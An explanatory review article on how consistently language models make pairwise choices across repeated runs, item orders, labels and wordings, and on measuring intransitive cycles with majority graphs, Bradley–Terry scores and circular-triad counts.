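# Consistency of language models' pairwise choices across repeated runs and groupings, and where the intransitive choices lie

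## What does it mean for a language model to prefer one item to another?

A simple way to study a large language model, a program that continues text, is to show it two items and ask it to pick one. The items may be jokes, work tasks, answers to a user's question or states of the world. Researchers use many such pairwise choices to rank things by how much a model seems to value them, tasks by how readily it takes them on or, when the model acts as a judge, other systems' answers. The method is much older than language models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists beverages, typewriter ribbons, lotteries and moral values among the things people have compared in pairs, and gives the usual reason for the method, that people find it easier to compare two items than to rank a long list.

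A ranking only makes sense if the choices behind it are consistent, and language models' choices are often only partly consistent. A model can answer the same question differently on a second try, or change its answer when the two items swap places in the prompt. It can also pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, in which case no ranking agrees with all three choices.

### What the word "preference" covers

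In most of this research, "preference" means a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about an inner state. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the word for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, say in a footnote that they mean only that a model behaves *as if* preference orderings had produced its choices. In this sense, "the model prefers B to C" means that it picks B more often than C under a stated prompt.

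Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that a single scale of utilities fits the choices of large models well, and concluded, partly on that ground, that value systems emerge in these models in a meaningful sense. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, argue that nobody can credit a model with weighing values against each other if its choices fit no ordering, but that a process with no moral content may still have produced choices that do fit one. This seems right, since a program that always picked whichever item comes first in the alphabet would pass every test of consistency without having any view of the items.

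It is also unclear whose preference a choice reveals. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that models reliably pick certain options, but that these preferences may belong to the persona the model adopts. So a measured preference is a property of a model together with its prompt, including any role the prompt assigns.

### From a prompt to a choice probability

The standard question is a forced choice between two items. Mazeika and colleagues show the model two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and require a one-letter reply. One of their pairs is saving a child from terminal illness and saving the weights of OpenAI's models from deletion. Wasson and colleagues show two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers,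 and ask for the number of the morally worse one. In both designs the model doesn't have to act on its answer, so economists would call it a stated preference. To measure revealed preferences, Wang and colleagues required the model to name its choice on the first line and then carry out the task it had picked.

A forced choice does not let respondents express indifference. In Cattelan's running example, of 303 students in Vienna who compared business schools for a semester abroad, 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris, and 26 had no preference. A forced choice would have recorded those 26 as preferring one of the two. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the format because an indifferent respondent still has to answer, and near-even choices easily produce spurious cycles in small samples. Chawla and colleagues report that language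 models frequently refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model's output is sampled. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. If the reply "A" has probability 0.8 and "B" has 0.2, the model answers A in about four of every five runs, where a run is one fresh query with one pair of items. The temperature setting controls how closely the draw follows these probabilities. At temperature 1 the procedure uses them unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. The *choice probability* is the probability that the model picks one item of a pair over the other, under a given prompt and sampling setting.

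There are two ways to obtain this number. Wasson and colleagues compute it directly from a single query by stopping the model before it generates its first token, taking the probabilities of "1" and "2", and rescaling them to add up to one. However, some providers do not disclose token probabilities, so they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. The model also cannot reason before it answers, and other studies have found that models reach different conclusions when they elaborate first.

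The alternative is to have the model answer many times and count its choices. Mazeika and colleagues ask most of their prompts ten times at temperature 1. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a benchmark in which a model acts as judge, also uses counts, because training a model for chat may leave its token probabilities poorly calibrated. At temperature 1, with the answer as the first token, both methods measure the same probability. They no longer do once the model writes anything before its answer. Counting also adds sampling error: a model choosing between two items with equal probability would split ten runs 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

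### The table of wins and the majority graph

Chawla and colleagues show the model each pair of items in four wordings of the prompt and in both orders, and repeat each version a fixed number of times. They label the items with random letters so that a preference for the letter A is not mistaken for a preference for an item. They discard replies that name neither item, then estimate the probability that the model chooses an item over the other as the fraction of usable replies for that pair that choose it.

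N items form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Their sets of 50 items give 1,225 pairs each, which is manageable. The 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues give 124,750, so that team queried only the pairs that an algorithm picked as informative and left the rest of the table empty.

Suppose a model compares all 15 pairs of six items, A to F, in each of 20 runs. Each cell gives the number of runs in which the model picked the row item over the column item.

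| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 11 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| **B** | 9 | – | 16 | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| **C** | 9 | 4 | – | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| **D** | 8 | 14 | 5 | – | 17 | 18 |
| **E** | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 13 |
| **F** | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | – |

The two cells for a pair always add up to 20: B won 16 runs against C, so C won 4 against B. (Twenty is also the number of repetitions that the psychologist Amos Tversky used in his 1969 experiment on people choosing between gambles. He had to slip in decoy questions so that participants would not simply remember their earlier answers. A fresh query to a language model carries no memory of the previous one, so decoys are unnecessary.)

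The *majority graph* keeps only the direction of each result. It has one arrow per pair, from the item that the model chose in more than half of the runs to the other item. For the table above, the arrows are:

```
A → B, C, D, E, F
B → C, E, F
C → D, E, F
D → B, E, F
E → F
```

A has an arrow to every other item, and F has no outgoing arrows. Between them, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. This closed chain is a *cycle*, and a cycle of exactly three items is also called a *circular triad*. B, C and D form a strongly connected component, or *block*, which is a largest set of items in which you can get from each item to every other by following the arrows. The graph has no other cycle.

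The graph also doesn't show how lopsided each result was. The arrow from A to B looks the same as the arrow from B to E, though the first stands for 11 wins out of 20 and the second for 19.

### Transitivity, weak and strong

A preference relation is *transitive* if, whenever it ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z. When a relation is transitive and covers every pair, one can give each item a number so that the preferred item in any pair has the higher number. A cycle, such as preferring B to C, C to D and D to B, rules this out, because B's number would have to be higher than itself. The classic worry about cycles is the money pump, in which someone with these preferences pays a little for each swap around the cycle and ends up with the original item and less money.

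That definition concerns yes-or-no preferences, but a language model yields probabilities. The most common way to extend it to probabilities is *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues note that in a forced choice, this holds exactly when the majority preferences are transitive. The example fails the condition at B, C and D. If every pair has an arrow, checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle has a circular triad among its items.

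*Strong stochastic transitivity* is stricter. Under the same premise, the probability of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two choice probabilities. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, Bob's thesis adviser is choosing a meeting place. He picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His choices satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one, which would require at least 90% for the last pair.

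Regenwetter and colleagues use the example of an adviser choosing where to meet a student. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 cases out of 30, the library over the coffee shop in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 out of 30. Her majority choices form a cycle, yet each choice followed a ranking, because she teaches in three different buildings on three different days and always picks the nearest meeting place. The example separates variability, in which preferences change over time, from structural inconsistency, in which no ranking can accommodate the preferences. A cycle in the majority graph, which totals choices over many runs, therefore does not show that any one run came from a circular preference.

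### Three ways to score the items

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each item x a single score s(x) and turns the gap between two scores into a choice probability:

P(x over y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y))

Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice, log(P/(1−P)), equal s(x) − s(y). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952; Cattelan notes that Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) proposed it independently. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to set a zero point, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. If an item wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite. Wang and colleagues fit the model with a penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite, and a term for any tendency to favour one position in the prompt.

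The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If s(x) ≥ s(y) ≥ s(z), the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and the probability of choosing the higher-scored item rises with the gap. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can therefore reproduce a cycle. The fitting procedure still returns scores for a table that contains one, and a reader can't detect the cycle from the scores alone. Mazeika and colleagues use the related Thurstone model, in which each item's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Because the variances can differ, this model can violate strong stochastic transitivity, but not weak stochastic transitivity.

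Two simpler scores can be computed directly from the table without assuming a model of how the choices arise. An item's *Borda score* is its average choice probability against all other items, and its *Copeland score* is the number of other items it beats by majority. Only the Borda score depends on the size of each majority. An item that wins every pair by 51 runs to 49 has the highest possible Copeland score but a Borda score of only 0.51, so the two scores can rank the same item quite differently. When weak stochastic transitivity holds, ranking by Copeland score recovers the majority order exactly, but cycles remove that guarantee. Wasson and colleagues use Copeland scores to recover the majority order, counting an exact tie as a win for both items.

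### Four kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" can mean at least four things in this research, and a model can show any one of them without the others.

The mildest form of inconsistency is a model answering the same question differently when asked again. This will eventually happen whenever the probability of choosing an item is strictly between 0 and 1. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, the judge's four answers to the same prompt all agreed for 73% to 79% of prompts, compared with 12.5% expected from coin flips. Disagreement between runs does not by itself rule out a consistent ranking. If a model picks the higher-ranked item of every pair 60% of the time, any single run is unreliable, but the majority graph is still transitive.

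Reversals caused by changing the order of the items are different, because the choice probability itself depends on which item comes first in the prompt. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that in 27 runs with older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, the share of choices going to the first-listed text ranged from 0.109 to 0.923. Most studies show each pair in both orders and average the results. This cancels a constant preference for one position but also hides it, because an item gets 10 wins out of 20 from a model that always picks the first item, and the same number on average from a model that picks at random.

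Mazeika and colleagues think that always picking A is how a model expresses indifference when the format forces a choice, and they show that utilities fit the choices better after averaging over both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that position matters mostly when the two options are close in utility. Neither result settles the matter, because a fixed bias toward the first option would produce both. It would cancel when averaged over the two orders, and it would mainly affect choices between options close in utility. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but moves 0.98 only to 0.99.

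A model's choices can form a cycle even if it answers every question the same way each time. For example, it could choose B over C, C over D, and D over B in every run and in both orders. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, when it had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. It chose the male athlete over the male executive, the male executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the male athlete. The last of these choices was a strong one.

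Finally, results can depend on how the experimenter groups items or answers for testing or averaging. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on violations of seven moral principles, sorted into six groups by severity and shown in both orders, which makes 12 sets of choices per model. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, it held for four of the five models, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the resulting ranking did not match the ranking from any of that model's 12 sets. A model might have good reason to rank grave wrongs differently from petty ones. But in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity, which is harder to justify.

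## Does the model make the same choice when the question is repeated?

If a model picks item X over item Y in k of n runs, the natural estimate of its choice probability p is the share k/n. The standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

with k/n standing in for the unknown p. In the six-item table above, A won 11 of its 20 runs against B, which gives an estimate of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.11. The true value could easily lie anywhere between 0.33 and 0.77. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs. The formula also fails for unanimous results. After 20 wins out of 20 it gives an error of zero, but a model with p = 0.86 would still produce such a streak about one time in twenty.

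Suppose a model picks X over Y with probability p on each independent run. Two runs disagree if the first picks X and the second Y, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the rate of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.48 at p = 0.6, and it peaks at 0.5 when the model is equally likely to pick either item. The rate of disagreement therefore distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones quite well, but barely distinguishes a weak preference from none.

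### Which results do 20 runs establish?

A majority in 20 runs may be due to chance. The usual check is to calculate how often 20 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven, in either direction.

| Split | How often a coin does this | Pairs in the six-item table (winner first) |
|---|---|---|
| 19–1 | 0.004% | B–E, B–F, C–F |
| 18–2 | 0.04% | C–E, D–F |
| 17–3 | 0.3% | D–E |
| 16–4 | 1.2% | B–C |
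| 15–5 | 4% | C–D |
| 14–6 | 12% | D–B |
| 13–7 | 26% | E–F |
| 12–8 | 50% | A–D, A–F |
| 11–9 | 82% | A–B, A–C, A–E |

By the common 5% standard, at least 15 wins out of 20 are needed to establish a majority. Eight of the fifteen arrows meet this standard. The seven that don't are all five of A's arrows, E over F, and D over B.

D over B matters most here, because the graph's only cycle depends on it. Twenty runs leave open whether the model prefers D to B at all, so they also leave open whether there is a cycle. If the model really picks D 70% of the time, about 50 runs would have an 80% chance of establishing it. A's narrow wins would take far more, about 780 runs for a true probability of 0.55. Adding up all of A's runs doesn't rescue its place at the top either: A won 57 out of 100, and a coin does at least that well about one time in ten. (None of this shows that the model is indifferent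 about A. The data are too thin for that as well.)

Testing fifteen pairs at once also makes false alarms more likely. If the model flipped a coin for every pair, there would be a 47% chance that an option in at least one pair won 15 or more times. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs corrects for this and raises the required number of wins to 17. Six arrows remain, showing that B, C and D each beat both E and F.

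### What temperature zero hides

At temperature 0, a model with p = 0.51 and a model with p = 0.99 both pick X every time. Setting the temperature to 0 could therefore turn all of A's 11–9 wins into 20–0 wins without any change in the model. Perfect agreement at this setting doesn't show how strong a preference is, and the model may still reverse its choice when the items swap places.

Low temperatures have the same effect to a lesser degree. For a one-token answer, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so a 55–45 preference at temperature 1 becomes 88–12 at temperature 0.1. So rerun agreement rates measured at different temperatures can't be compared directly.

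Models that run on a provider's servers still vary a little at temperature 0, although in principle their answers should never change. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that temperature 0 reduced inconsistency but did not remove it, and lists batching, quantization (storing numbers at lower precision) and floating-point arithmetic as possible causes. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that processes many users' queries in one batch may change that order as its load changes. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. If the model writes a few sentences before it answers, a different word near the start can change everything after it.

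Caching can also produce perfect agreement by accident. Some systems store replies and return the stored one when the same query comes in again, so the model isn't run a second time. An experimenter has to turn caching off.

### How often do models agree with themselves?

Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The answers in each pair were close in quality by design. The "flip rate", the share of runs that went against the majority, averaged 13.6%. This is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. If a pair has a flip rate of 10%, two runs disagree 18% of the time.

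Most of the instability came from a minority of close pairs. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the pairs had no flips. But 8 of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between runs, so some flips may come from the order rather than from sampling. The study reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, which won the majority for 21 of the 29 questions. But the paper uses "A" both for one fixed answer and for whichever answer came first, so it is hard to tell whether the model favoured the first position or a particular answer.

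In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 runs was enough on average to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, and the more variable questions needed 15. Easy pairs lower this average. If the model picks one item of a pair with probability 0.6 on each run, a majority of 11 runs favors that item only about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs.

Other studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For a two-way choice in which both verdicts are equally common, alpha is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement, so a disagreement rate of 0.18 gives an alpha of 0.64. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three models as judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to compare, and found alphas of 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the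 three, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases. Leaving ties aside, this means any two of its runs disagreed on about 26% of cases on average.

Consistency is much higher at temperature 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at that setting with caching off, and its consistency test ran each item three to five times. Some judges, including Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rerun reliability above 0.95. The paper also cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

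PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* reports a test with more repetitions. It is a documentation page for a software package that checks choices for cycles, not a peer-reviewed study, and it covers only GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The model chose from menus of two or three actions, such as filing a bug report or passing a customer's complaint to an account manager. Across 20 repetitions at temperature 0.7, it gave mixed answers on only 8% to 12% of menus.

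The same model was less consistent when the set of options changed. In the temperature-0 test, 74% to 92% of cases were free of cycles, depending on the scenario. Some failures came from larger sets of options. In one hiring case, the model preferred a phone screen to putting the candidate on hold, but chose to hold once automatic rejection was also an option. According to the documentation, the inconsistency is structural and not noise. That seems plausible for this model, but a failure at temperature 0 could also come from a nearly even pair, since this setting turns a 51–49 preference into a firm choice.

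### Separating chance from the effects of the prompt

Random variation is what remains when the prompt stays exactly the same. Position bias is a tendency to favour the item in one place, label bias a tendency to favour an item because of its name, such as "A" or "1", and wording effects come from changes in the question that should make no difference. The usual prompt mixes up the first two biases, because the first item is nearly always called A. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the order and the label independently. Here is an invented example, showing the probability that a model picks X over Y:

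| | X has label A | X has label B |
|---|---|---|
| **X comes first** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **X comes second** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

X wins 70% of the time on average across the four combinations of position and label. Coming first raises its win rate by 30 percentage points (85% against 55%), and having the label A raises it by 10 (75% against 65%). An experimenter who only swapped the items, always labeling the first one A, would see X win 90% of the time when first and 50% when second, and couldn't tell how much of the 40-point gap came from the label.

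The experimenter repeats all four cells under several versions of the question to isolate wording effects. To isolate random variation, they run each cell several times and count only disagreements within a cell. In this example, two runs from the same cell disagree 37% of the time on average, while two runs from randomly chosen cells disagree 42% of the time. The difference is always twice the variance of the cell probabilities, so a position effect of 30 points and a label effect of 10 together add only 5 points of disagreement. Disagreement between reruns is therefore a poor way to detect position bias, even when the experimenter shuffles the order between runs.

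Chawla and colleagues' experiment comes close to this full design, but its random labels average out any label bias without measuring it.

Judges differ widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for one position departs from one half. On MT-Bench this departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position received 69% of Qwen's verdicts. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (bias 0.125) were also among the most repeatable judges. A judge can be both biased and repeatable, since one that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. A low figure doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because a judge that favours the first position for half of the pairs and the second for the other half would score zero.

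Position bias also mostly affects close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on school texts and student essays. The models reversed their choices mainly on pairs with similar human ratings. Earlier evidence for this pattern used the model's own fitted utilities to measure closeness, so the human ratings provide an independent check. The pattern does not hold everywhere. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues tested, swapping the descriptions sometimes moved a principle from one end of the ranking nearly to the other.

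Labels seem to have a smaller effect, but there is less evidence. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models to rank four answers to exam questions, and replaced the answers' letter labels with numbers or Roman numerals. The rankings stayed 87% to 93% similar. But the first option always had the first label, so the test couldn't detect a preference for "A" over "B". When the same models compared answers in pairs at temperature 0, they kept their choice for only 67% to 83% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

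Yagubyan tested the effect of wording by comparing two equivalent versions of the judging prompt on ten questions, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Some of those changes are probably due to chance. If the model is equally likely to choose either option in a pair, two sets of 20 runs will often have different majorities even with the same wording, so the comparison needs a baseline of repeated runs of one prompt.

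### Estimating an error rate without right answers

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) estimates a model's error rate from how often its choice changes when the two texts are shown in the opposite order. The method assumes that every pair has a true winner and that the model picks the wrong text with probability ε in each query, whatever the order. The model compares each pair twice, once in each order. Both answers are right with probability (1 − ε)², both are wrong with probability ε², and they conflict with probability 2ε(1 − ε), the same formula as for rerun disagreement.

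Li estimates ε from the scores of the whole ranking rather than solving for it directly. A text gets +1 for each pair it wins in both orders, −1 for each pair it loses in both, and 0 for each pair where the two orders conflict. (Li calls the total a Copeland score, although it also subtracts losses.) Without errors, N texts would score N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Li simulates tables with error rates from 0 to 0.5 and picks the ε whose simulated scores differ from this sequence by about as much as the model's do, over sets of 2 to 100 texts.

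Li tested six models at temperature 0.1 on five kinds of text. For slogans, poems and scientific abstracts, the estimated error rates were mostly between 2.5% and 17%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 40% on slogans and 34% on abstracts. For paragraphs of random or invented words, which have no real winner, the rates were about 20% to 50%.

The assumption of independent errors fits these data badly. GPT-4.1 mini gave conflicting answers for 39% of the pairs of poems, but its fitted error rate of 13% implies conflicts in only 23%. The share of conflicts barely changed across three runs (39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%). With 4,950 pairs and new random errors in each run, it should have varied by about 0.7 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the conflicts were mostly in the same pairs each time, because the order of the two poems decided the answer.

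In the clearest case, Qwen 2.5 chose the same position in both orders for every pair of paragraphs of random English words, so its two choices always conflicted. A fixed position bias produces this result, whereas independent errors could never produce conflicts in more than half of the pairs. Li also fits a version with separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second, but the search caps both rates at 0.5, so conflicts still can't exceed half of the pairs. ε is therefore best read as a rough index of how much a model's reversals disturb a ranking, not as the probability that a given answer is wrong.

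Under Li's formulas, the best of N texts gets its exact score only if all 2(N − 1) answers about it are right. At an error rate of 2.5%, the lowest in the study, the chance of this is 78% for 6 texts and under 1% for 100. However, a text can lose a point or two and still come first.

Small changes in wording shifted these results a lot, and not always in the same direction. When the prompt no longer mentioned that the texts were abstracts, DeepSeek V3's share of conflicting pairs rose from 46% to 88%, while Gemini's fell from 77% to 36%. Because position bias under one wording may be very different under another, a balanced design should combine every wording with both orders.

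### Reading the probability directly

Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the start of the reply, which gives p without sampling error. Estimating p by counting answers is much slower, because a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 runs when the model is equally likely to choose either option. The p read from the probabilities still applies to only one prompt, so position, label and wording can affect it as much as they affect a sampled answer.

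Wasson and colleagues used this method to check whether each set had a single ranking in which the model chose the higher-ranked option of every pair with a probability of at least 0.9. Two sampled runs would then disagree on a pair at most 18% of the time. Only 8 of the 60 sets passed, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's majority choices followed a single ranking in 9 of its 12 sets, but none of the 12 met the stricter standard.

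Rescaling can be misleading if the model rarely starts its reply with either digit. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.06, "2" has 0.02, and the rest goes to words like "Both" or "I". Rescaling gives 0.75 for the first option, even though the two digits together have a probability of only 8%. Sampled replies would show the refusals and hedges.

A bigger problem is the missing reasoning. When a model reasons first, its choice probability is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might produce, each weighted by how likely it is:

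P(X) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(X given that reasoning)

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning texts lead it to X and 30% to Y, and after each one it states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The probability that it chooses X is then about 0.70. Without reasoning, the first-token probability of X might be 0.5 or 0.9, since the model hasn't yet written the text that will decide its answer. After reasoning, the answer token's probability of being X is either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which reasoning the model wrote. Estimating the 0.70 therefore requires repeated runs of the whole reply, and Wasson and colleagues' numbers may not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

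Reading a model's probabilities directly removes sampling error, but the probabilities can still conflict across pairs. Qian, Sun and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?*, report such inconsistencies in the comparison probabilities of language-model judges and find that they limit how well the probabilities can be used to rank items.

### Faithful repetition and cycles

Models that give stable answers often give transitive ones too. Across the judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, violations of transitivity and order reversals had a correlation of 0.93. But neither property guarantees the other. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a program could draw a new random ranking for each run and follow it perfectly. Its choices would never form a cycle within a run, but they would be unrelated from one run to the next. Another program could give the same cyclic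 answers every time.

They found a milder version of this contrast in three small open-weight models, which ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment at temperature 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings from run to run on all four datasets but did worst on circular triads in three of them. Llama-3-8B did best on circular triads in all four. Each run used a fresh sample of 40% of the pairs, so the comparison measures the stability of the final ranking, not of individual answers.

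More runs can show that an apparent cycle was due to chance, as might happen with the 14–6 result for D over B in the six-item table. But if a model gives the same cyclic answers in every run, repeating the questions only makes it more certain that the cycle is real.

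## How is the amount of intransitivity measured?

The simplest measure is a pass-or-fail test, which a majority graph fails if it contains a cycle. Wasson and colleagues use this test, but it is harsh. Llama 4 failed it in seven of its eight sets of choices about the four most severe groups of violations, yet those seven sets contained only nine circular triads in total. Seven moral principles form 35 triads per set, and a model that flipped a coin for every pair would average almost nine circular triads in a single set. Llama 4's choices were therefore far from random, which a pass-or-fail result can't show. Researchers also use at least five measures of how intransitive choices are, and these can give quite different impressions of the same data.

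### Counting circular triads

With n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads, or C(n,3) for short. You can count the circular ones without inspecting a single triad. If a triad isn't circular, exactly one of its items beats the other two. An item with a Copeland score of s does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, or C(s,2), one for each pair of items it beats. Subtracting these from the total leaves the circular triads:

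circular triads = C(n,3) − Σ C(s,2)

In the six-item table, the Copeland scores of A to F are 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The sum is 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 19, and six items form 20 triads, so there is one circular triad, the cycle of B, C and D.

The formula uses only the Copeland scores, so two majority graphs with the same scores have the same number of circular triads, even if their arrows differ. The count therefore gives little information about where the cycles are.

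A raw count also grows with the number of items. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith dealt with this in 1940 by dividing it by the largest number possible, which gives the Kendall–Smith coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads) / (largest possible number)

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives the largest possible number as (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. For six items it is 8, so the example has ζ = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A ζ of 1 means the choices fit a ranking perfectly.

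Pokharel and colleagues chose this coefficient partly because it can be computed without an answer key. They also argue that any method of turning choices into a ranking has to resolve the cycles, so the ranking depends more on the method when there are more circular triads.

Interpreting ζ requires a comparison with chance. The three arrows in a triad can point in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chooses by coin flip makes a quarter of all triads circular on average. Its average ζ is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n.

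| Items | Circular triads from coin flips (average) | Largest possible number | ζ from coin flips (average) | Chance of no cycle at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 0.375 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 8.75 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.24% |
| 8 | 14 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.015% |
| 50 | 4,900 | 5,200 | 0.06 | practically zero |

A ζ of 0.5 is thus no better than chance for five items, but far better than chance for 50. Even the 0.875 of the six-item table is less impressive than it looks, since a coin would produce one circular triad or none about 5% of the time. (The lopsided wins over E and F are much better evidence that the model isn't choosing at random.)

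A low ζ is ambiguous too. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a rock–paper–scissors arrangement with three groups of items. Every item in the first group beats every item in the second, the second group beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. Items within a group are evenly matched. With many items, ζ is close to 0, as it is for coin flips, although most of these choices are completely predictable.

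Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also show that the coefficient can be much less precise than the classical theory implies. That theory treats the choices as coin flips, for which the number of circular triads among n items typically varies by an amount on the order of n^1.5. When some items tend to lie in more circular triads than others, the variation is on the order of n^2.5, which for 50 items is 50 times as much, ignoring constants. So ζ may depend a good deal on which jokes or answers the experimenter sampled.

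The triad count is also a rather weak statistical test. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found, in simulations where each comparison recorded the size of the win, that a Kendall–Smith test had limited power to detect data that no single set of scores could fit. The paper attributes this to the test's reliance on separate triads. A test that combined information from all the comparisons did substantially better.

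### Sampling larger subsets

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) draw up to 1,000 random subsets of K items and report the share that contain no cycle, written s_tran(K). The six-item table is small enough to check every subset. Its one cycle appears in 1 of the 20 three-item subsets, 3 of the 15 four-item subsets, 3 of the 6 five-item subsets and the only six-item subset. So for the same data, s_tran(K) falls from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.50 and 0 as K rises from 3 to 6.

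The chance baseline also falls as the number of items grows. K items form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible patterns of arrows, of which K! are rankings. (The paper puts the number of patterns at 2^K, which must be a slip, since five items would then have only 32 patterns but 120 rankings.) For five items, 120 of 1,024 patterns are free of cycles, or about 12%. For seven items, the figure is 5,040 of 2,097,152, or 0.24%. Coin flips would therefore pass Wasson and colleagues' test in about one set out of 400, whereas their five models passed in 36 sets out of 60.

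This measure has an advantage over ζ because its baseline depends only on K. For five-item subsets, the baseline is 12% whether the full set has 8 items or 50.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, on subsets of five items. The models judged which summary was more coherent, which document was more relevant to a query, and which event in a short story came later. When the models answered directly, 68% to 97% of the subsets were free of cycles. When they reasoned first, this share fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 88% to 41% on the stories. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply different standards to different pairs when it writes out its reasoning. Random variation in the reasoning could also be responsible, because it can change the model's choice when two items are close.

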